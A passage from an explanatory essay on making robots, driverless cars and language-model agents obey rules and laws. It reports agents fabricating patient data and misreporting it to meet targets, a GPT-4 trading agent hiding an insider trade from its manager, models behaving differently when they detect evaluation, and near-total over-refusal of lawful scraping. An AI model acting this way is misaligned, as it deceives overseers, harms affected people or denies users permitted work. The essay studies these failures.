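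Strict priority still selects an option, but which one depends on how the designer compares violations. If each violation counts as 1, all three options tie and the van chooses among them using the learned reward. If the designer ranks the rules by seriousness, the van commits the least serious violation. Someone then has to decide whether two minor violations are better than one serious one, and the law may not specify this.

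In this example, no available action is lawful, so a filter that allows only lawful actions blocks them all. Designers usually add a fallback, such as stopping, but here stopping is the worst choice.

An agent can avoid some of these traps by planning further ahead. A van can avoid getting stuck in a junction by checking that the road beyond is clear, but it may still get stuck if a lorry breaks down just ahead.

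### When the detector is wrong

All four mechanisms depend on recognising a violation. If a detector wrongly marks a lawful street as closed, the van stays lawful but is limited to the routes still marked open. Even a perfect filter will let the van enter a closed street if the detector marks that street as open.

A low error rate in tests can be misleading, because a planner doesn't pick streets at random. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of closed streets. If a district has 50 closed streets that would make good short cuts, and errors are independent, the detector has a 39% chance of missing at least one. A planner that compares every route will find the missed street and may use it on every trip.

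Making the detector more sensitive produces false alarms. If a van meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 1,000 and the detector wrongly reports one on 1% of the other trips, there are about ten false alarms for every real bus. Each false alarm makes the van stop for no reason, which is hazardous and tempts the operator to raise the detection threshold.

### Three experiments with demonstrated limits

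Recent experiments test agents that must follow a rule they can learn only from demonstrations. Reward and violations have to be considered together, because an agent that does nothing rarely breaks a rule.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) presents SCOPIL, which maximises the known reward and the entropy of its choices while keeping its policy close to the demonstrated one. An adjusted multiplier sets how much closeness matters. SCOPIL never estimates a cost or a forbidden region. Its limit applies to the distance from the demonstrators, so the agent would also learn their violations.

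The agent tilts a maze board to roll a ball into a hole without letting it drop below a line or cross a circle. People supplied 40 games for each version of the maze. The comparison methods are the constraint-learning method of Malik and colleagues and an agent that ignores the rules.

| Maze | Method | Reward per game | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, one circle | SCOPIL | −13.46 | 0.087 |
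| One line, one circle | Malik and colleagues | −11.88 | 1.54 |
| One line, one circle | Rules ignored | −11.31 | 1.99 |
| Same, with both ways round the circle shown | SCOPIL | −16.16 | 0.025 |
| Two lines, seven circles | SCOPIL | −21.84 | 1.71 |

In the simple maze, SCOPIL gives up some reward but nearly eliminates violations. Papadopoulos and Vouros say the older method failed because some people in the demonstrations passed the circle on the left and others on the right, and the learned policy went between the two, through the circle. Fixing SCOPIL's multiplier at 1.05 made it less effective at following the rules.

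With nine constraints, SCOPIL broke a rule on 2.8% of its steps, even though it started from the same positions as the demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros say it satisfies constraints "softly" and leave hard constraints to future work. They also warn that such methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value.

Their next method, SafeQIL, drops the multiplier. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action. A classifier gives the probability p that a state resembles the demonstrated ones, and the agent learns from the mixed reward

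p × (task reward) + (1 − p) × ln p.

In a familiar state, the adjusted reward is close to the task reward. In an unfamiliar state with p = 0.1, a task reward of 5 becomes 0.5 − 2.07 = −1.57. Training also includes a term that discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the demonstrated action in the most similar known state.

The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks. Each cell in the table gives the reward per episode and then the safety cost. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over constraints.

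| Task | Rules ignored | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box with a car | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

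SafeQIL cuts the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the agent that ignores the rules, but never to zero. On three of the four tasks, the people it learned from earned more reward than SafeQIL and broke no rules. On the button task, VICRL has a lower cost than SafeQIL largely because it fails at the task, so the cost alone is misleading. Removing the part of SafeQIL's training that draws directly on the demonstrations lowered its cost on the goal task from 34.2 to 8.4, but also lowered its reward from 5.3 to −3.7.

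More demonstrations generally made the results worse. On the goal task, with eight times as many demonstrations, SafeQIL's cost plus one standard deviation was slightly higher than that of the agent that ignored the rules. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrators' habits changed between recording sessions, so the larger logs contained conflicting actions for similar situations. They haven't tested this explanation separately.

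Yang and Sibai learned a runtime filter instead of a policy. Their method needs safe demonstrations, a model of how the system moves, and a controller that performs the task without regard to safety. It first learns a constraint by comparing the demonstrations with what the filtered controller would do. It then uses the constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural network on the labels to serve as the barrier function. This training does not prove that the network is a valid barrier function.

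| Simulated system | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Simple car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

For the quadrotor, the filter works well with true labels, so most of the collisions come from errors in the learned labels. To save training time, Yang and Sibai searched a coarse grid of controls instead of retraining the filter in every round. This shortcut contributed to the errors. Without it, training took about 25% longer, but collisions fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%.

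With ROCBF, an older method for learning barrier functions, the point robot also had no collisions, but it reached its goal only 9.8% of the time. All the demonstrations came from programs that already used barrier functions. Every rule was a physical limit: an obstacle, the ground or, for the pendulum, a permitted range of motion.

### Automated cars and stopped school buses

Engineers can write down a traffic rule and still fail to enforce it on public roads. In Texas and many other places, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing red lights or an extended stop arm. On 17 October 2025, after media reports, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December.

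In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the defect to software features meant to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that was stopping or stopped for a school bus could determine that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

These features were not new, but according to the filing, the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it installed an update so that the cars no longer prioritise keeping out of others' way over staying stopped for the bus.

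The filing describes a problem that all four mechanisms face, though it isn't evidence about IRL because it doesn't mention a learned reward. Two requirements conflicted, the wrong one took priority, and a change to a predictor made the conflict appear in practice.

The violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 of them and Atlanta's schools nine. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't penalise companies, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

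On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan, asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

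This sequence of events differs from the one in the recall filing. The car stopped correctly, then moved after receiving a wrong answer about a fact the rule depends on. Reordering priorities doesn't prevent that kind of error. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so an observer learning from that street's traffic could easily conclude that passing is normal.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had fixed the defect. It did so because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

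Waymo also says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). The school districts' counts can't confirm or refute this, because they don't include how many stopped buses the cars met. The company's chief safety officer cites thousands of safe encounters a week nationwide. An average limit of 0.02 would permit at least 20 violations for every thousand encounters, and a system could meet that limit even if children were boarding during every violation.

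Both school districts asked for a simpler rule that would ban Waymo rides while children are travelling to and from school. Waymo accepted a similar restriction in 2026, after finding that its cars might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits on where the cars could operate while it worked on a permanent remedy. A ban on rides during school travel times depends only on time and location, so it would work even if a car misread a signal or a remote worker gave a wrong answer, but it would also stop every lawful trip in those hours.

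## Language-model agents, the law and human values

Time and location are enough to define a ban on rides during school travel times. Such a rule is much harder to write for a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment account. The same agent may buy supplies and build a website, so many areas of law can apply to it, and nobody can list every forbidden action in advance. Its developers also rely on a learned reward, but they usually infer it from people's judgements rather than people's behaviour.

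### Rewards learned from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

Reward models commonly use the same formula as the methods that learn from ranked trips. If people choose response A over response B in 88% of comparisons, A's score is about 2 higher than B's. IRL makes the same inference from a noisily rational driver's choices. The comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the model's choice because it chooses only among responses to that prompt.

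Training the language model uses a similar formula in the other direction. To keep the model close to its original behaviour, developers usually subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old. The best policy is then

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the original probability of response y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum-entropy formula, except that it starts from the original model's habits instead of treating all responses alike. If the original model gave response A 10% of the time and B otherwise, a score gap of 2 raises A's share to 45% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.5.

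Learning from comparisons differs from IRL mainly in its data. A lawful driver's log contains no trips through a closed bus lane, so it holds no evidence about what the lane is worth. A person comparing responses can judge a lawful one against an unlawful one without anybody breaking the law. But the resulting score can reflect only what that person notices. Someone comparing two web page designs can't see whether the designer had a licence for the photograph. Reward models can also give higher scores for superficial features such as tone, formality or length, according to *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025).

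A single score also combines rules with preferences, just as an observer does when they treat a fine as part of the driver's reward. If a response answers a question well but reveals a customer's address, the score doesn't show how much the response gained for the answer or lost for revealing the address.

### Separating helpfulness from harm

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues proposed scoring helpfulness and harm separately. People judge which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learns a cost from the harmfulness judgements. Training then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. A developer can tighten the limit by retraining the language model, without collecting new comparisons. Chua and colleagues report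 that the method reduced harmful responses more than ordinary RLHF, without much loss of helpfulness.

The learned cost measures what the people making the comparisons consider harmful, which may differ from what the law forbids. The limit is also a soft constraint, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause rare but serious harm.

In 2025, Chua and colleagues proposed learning the constraints from examples of good text, such as a correct, polite answer, and bad text, such as an answer that insults the user. Their framework infers a reward and one or more constraints from these examples, then trains the language model to earn reward within those constraints. Because the examples are labelled, the framework doesn't have to infer why a demonstrator avoided something, but somebody has to supply examples of each kind of violation.

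Their experiment tests much less than this. An agent crosses a grid of 25 rooms and receives its position as a sentence, such as "You are in room (2, 1)." One room is dangerous, and a second becomes dangerous during training. The researchers set the reward in advance. The learned constraint is a table with one number for each room and direction, so the method doesn't produce a rule in words. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on the same task. The results below are averages over ten trials, measured after the second room became dangerous.

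| Agent | Constraint | Episodes that reached the goal safely | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table | None | 19% | 2.59 |
| Simple table | Learned | 23% | 1.52 |
| Simple table | Written by hand | 21% | 1.86 |
| DistilBERT | None | 29% | 2.18 |
| DistilBERT | Learned | 20% | 0 |
| DistilBERT | Written by hand | 90% | 0.04 |

With the learned constraint, DistilBERT never entered a dangerous room, but it reached the goal in only one in five episodes, so the lack of violations means little on its own. The reported spread is consistent with two trials that always reached the goal and eight that never did. With a handwritten constraint, the same model usually reached the goal and committed about one violation in every 28 episodes.

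For the simple table, the differences between the learned and handwritten constraints are small compared with the variation between trials. Still, the experiment shows that a program can learn a few dangers from labelled examples and adapt when a new one appears. No one has yet tested whether a language model can learn a legal rule from text in this way.

### Do agents obey the law while they work?

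Several groups have recently measured how often existing agents break rules during ordinary tasks. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) placed agents in simulated European organisations and gave them harmless-looking requests in six areas of law, including data protection and competition. They wrote 60 requests, expanded them to 600, and checked the agents' commands against a list of unlawful choices, each with a legal citation.

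*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had agents choose a picture for a website, a piece of merchandise or a pitch deck. Half of the 200 available images were in the public domain and half were under copyright. The images formed lookalike pairs, so an agent had to read the copyright notice in the file's metadata to tell them apart. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) asked agents to scrape (automatically copy) the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping.

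Two further tests give an agent a rule in its instructions and a reason to break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), a purchasing agent has to buy toner under a regulation that requires suppliers to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 tasks in which breaking a legal, ethical or safety limit helps the agent meet a performance target. Its revised results include models from 2026.

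| Test | Rule in the instructions | Models | Violations, best model | Violations, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichkovski and colleagues | No | 7 | 44.7% | 61.9% |
| Hui and colleagues | No | 11 | 38.3% | 50.0% |
| Imperial and colleagues | No | 6 | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Okamoto and colleagues | Yes | 12 | 10.5% | 56.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | 12 | 0% | 62.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because complying is easier in some tests than in others. An agent that picked images without looking at the metadata would break copyright about half the time, so the worst model in that test did no better than chance. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations and found that in about 45 of them the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it read the copyright notice and used the picture anyway, for example because it assumed the user had already bought the rights.

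Some of the other figures also need caution. Lichkovski and colleagues discarded every trial in which the agent didn't call the necessary tool, about 70% of trials in the worst category. The purchasing figures appear to average over several wordings of the regulation. Under one of these, certification isn't mandatory, so some purchases counted as failures weren't clearly unlawful.

### What makes agents comply

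Mentioning the law usually helps agents comply, but not always. When Hui and colleagues told agents to respect copyright, violations dropped to between 10% and 25%. Lichkovski and colleagues added the text of the relevant legislation and an instruction to comply. This made almost no difference, though they tried it with only one model. In the scraping test, the full text of a website's terms and a strong legal warning raised compliance to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 but only to 13.8% for Qwen3 Max.

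An agent can also avoid violations by refusing everything. To check for this, Imperial and colleagues repeated the request for 269 websites that do not prohibit scraping. Claude Opus 4.6 gave these results:

| Added to the request | Prohibited sites it did not scrape | Other sites it refused to scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to comply with the terms | 40.1% | 16.4% |
| Text of the terms | 83.6% | 8.2% |
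| Text and instruction | 82.4% | 6.7% |
| Instruction to ignore the terms | 99.7% | 98.5% |

With the terms in its prompt, Claude distinguished fairly well between websites that prohibited scraping and those that did not. When told to ignore the terms, it refused almost every request for both kinds of website. A test that counted only violations would have ranked this near-total refusal as the best result.

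Information about penalties can reduce compliance. When the purchasing agents were given a firm rule but no information about enforcement, ten of the twelve models always bought from a certified supplier. Okamoto and colleagues then told the agents that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount they would save by breaking the rule. Compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%.

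This resembles the earlier test of whether a driver treats a bus-lane ban as a price or as a rule. The seven models whose compliance dropped behaved at least partly as if the fine were a price. Another possible explanation for the drop is that weak enforcement made the regulation look unimportant.

Performance targets had a similar effect. In one task from Li and colleagues, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results with invented values and described the originals as probable data entry errors. Models often judged their own conduct unethical when the researchers asked afterwards, so ignorance of the ethical limit does not explain these failures. Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors. The violation rate rose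 in four product families and fell in five.

Pressure from a manager can also lead agents to break rules. Okamoto and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trading agent under pressure to perform. It made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning from its manager. Okamoto and colleagues also found that demands from managers greatly reduced compliance among their purchasing agents.

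Human demonstrations would not automatically solve the problem, because an agent would also learn any violations they contain. When Hui and colleagues tested people without reminding them about copyright, the participants chose a restricted picture about 36% of the time, almost as often as the best model. With a reminder, their violation rate fell to between 0% and 7%, lower than any model's. Demonstrations from people who have just read the rule may therefore be much better training data than recordings of ordinary work.

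### The case for using the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the user. They argue that an agent that only serves its user would help a criminal as readily as anyone else, and that there may be a market for such agents. Human agents, such as employees, must obey the law whatever their employer wants. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider the law a more legitimate standard than values chosen by AI developers, who are not representative of society. Hernandez Delgado (2025) sets out and criticises their argument in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

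Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) develop the argument from legitimacy in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. In a democracy, legislators debate laws in public and citizens can object to them. Courts have to give reasons for their decisions, and each real dispute they settle makes the law more precise. By contrast, companies write most of the principles for their models with little public involvement.

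The argument also applies to IRL. A learner can infer what a driver wants from the driver's log, but the log doesn't record the choices of the people who live along the route. A speed limit protects them even if no learner observes their preferences. The argument is weaker for legal duties that no legislature debated, such as those in the scraping test's website terms, which companies wrote.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave a further reason in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares a reward function to an incomplete contract. An employment contract can't cover every situation, because nobody can foresee them all and some kinds of conduct are hard to describe or verify. A reward function is incomplete for the same reasons. Contracts between people still work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker who has to move boxes quickly knows not to knock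 over a vase on the way, though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such implied terms, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to draw on law and custom too.

### When lawful behaviour is better behaviour

Making an agent lawful changes its choice only if it would otherwise have broken the law. Whether people are better off depends on what the agent does instead. The table compares three cases using invented values. Each bracket gives the learned reward, which the agent maximises, followed by the true value to people.

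| Situation | Choice without the law | Choice with the law | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law forbids falsifying patient records | Falsify them (5, −10) | Report the shortfall (2, 3) | +13 |
| The law allows the sale of an unsuitable phone contract | Sell it (4, −2) | Sell it (4, −2) | 0 |
| A segregation law forbids serving a hotel guest | Serve the guest (4, 4) | Turn the guest away (0, −5) | −9 |

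Whether lawfulness improves alignment overall depends on how often each case occurs and how much is at stake. The compliance tests don't show whether it does, because they count violations without measuring whether people would have been better off. The regret bound for hard rules doesn't show this either, because it compares an agent only with the best lawful policy, which is itself harmful in the third row.

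Supporters of legal alignment accept the second row. The law permits many harmful acts, and Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a lower bound that other alignment methods have to supplement. This is a reasonable answer, but it means a lawful agent still needs a good reward for choosing among lawful actions.

The objection in the third row is harder to answer. Laws can embody the biases of dominant groups and lag behind social change, as Hernandez Delgado notes. Kolt and colleagues reply that people can amend or repeal laws, and that an agent designed to follow current law would then follow the new version. They also limit their claim about legitimacy to democratic societies under the rule of law. But a later amendment doesn't help the guest turned away today, and someone still has to judge which governments make legitimate law. People have also helped change unjust laws by breaking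 them openly, which a strictly lawful agent would never do.

Laws also differ between countries. An agent might have a developer in California, a server in Ireland and a user in Brazil, and its actions might affect someone in Japan. Courts have rules for deciding which country's law applies, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could combine those rules with location data and legal databases. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the final say. If the agent can choose where to carry out a task, it may also learn to pick the country with the most permissive laws, much as Alcaraz's norm-avoiding agents learn to bring about exceptions.

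### Following the letter of the law

Even within one country, the law does not settle every case, and some of its concepts fit agents badly. Many crimes require intent, and it is unclear what intent would mean for a language model. Kolt and colleagues point out that judges have long applied old rules to new situations, using precedent, the wording of a statute and its purpose. Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to the written principles that guide language models.

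Hernandez Delgado doubts that this avoids the problem of values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may find an action that technically complies but defeats the law's purpose. Following the spirit of the law means working out that purpose, which takes moral and social judgement, so aligning an agent with the law again requires aligning it with values.

Interpreting a legal rule requires some value judgment, especially for standards such as reasonable care, but it is a narrower task than deciding what is good. A judge starts from a text and earlier rulings, which exclude many answers, and has to give reasons that a higher court can check. An agent working in the same way would still need values, but they would have less influence on the result.

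### Compliance under observation

Hernandez Delgado is more worried about what she calls "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. An observer has the same difficulty telling whether a driver stays out of a bus lane out of respect for the rule or fear of the camera.

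Her proposed remedies include a benchmark that compares compliance across contexts, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model describes itself, and monitoring after release. Okamoto and colleagues already tried to make their test hard to recognise by setting it in a realistic office chat. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, which makes these violations easier to detect. The share of violations in which the agent didn't mention the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% between models, and two of the most compliant models had the highest shares.

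The worry applies equally to an agent trained to be kind or honest, so it is no reason to prefer values to laws, but it weakens the claim that obedience to law is technically easier to achieve. Hernandez Delgado says that O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot reliably produce law-following agents, but don't explain why obedience to law should be easier to achieve.

Legal sanctions might help where training fails. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving agents legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado finds existing legal models for this in Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts, which are not legal persons but hold separate assets that can pay for fines and damages. A regulator could also refuse to authorise an agent before release or withdraw its access to computers afterwards. Fines alone may be less effective, because some of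 the purchasing agents complied less often when told the size of the fine.

### Agents that shape the law

All these proposals assume that people make the rules and agents follow them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that very capable agents will also use the law, by signing contracts and going to court, and will help to write, interpret and enforce it. Language models can already draft legislation and write opinions like those of judges.

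A constraint offers much less protection if the agent can change it. Suppose a company's agents draft a bill that legalises a profitable but harmful practice, write persuasive submissions in its favour and wait for the legislature to pass it. The agents may do all this without breaking any law, in which case they would pass a test of legal compliance.

Kolt replies that people can still influence how this develops. He describes legal alignment as including both obedience to existing laws and respect for the values that keep legal institutions legitimate and robust. He expects humans and agents to reshape the law together, and hopes that this will preserve human agency. But if current law allows agents to lobby for their own interests, an agent that respects those values has to refrain from doing so. Its developers would have to instil that restraint separately, because training it to obey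 the law would not be enough.
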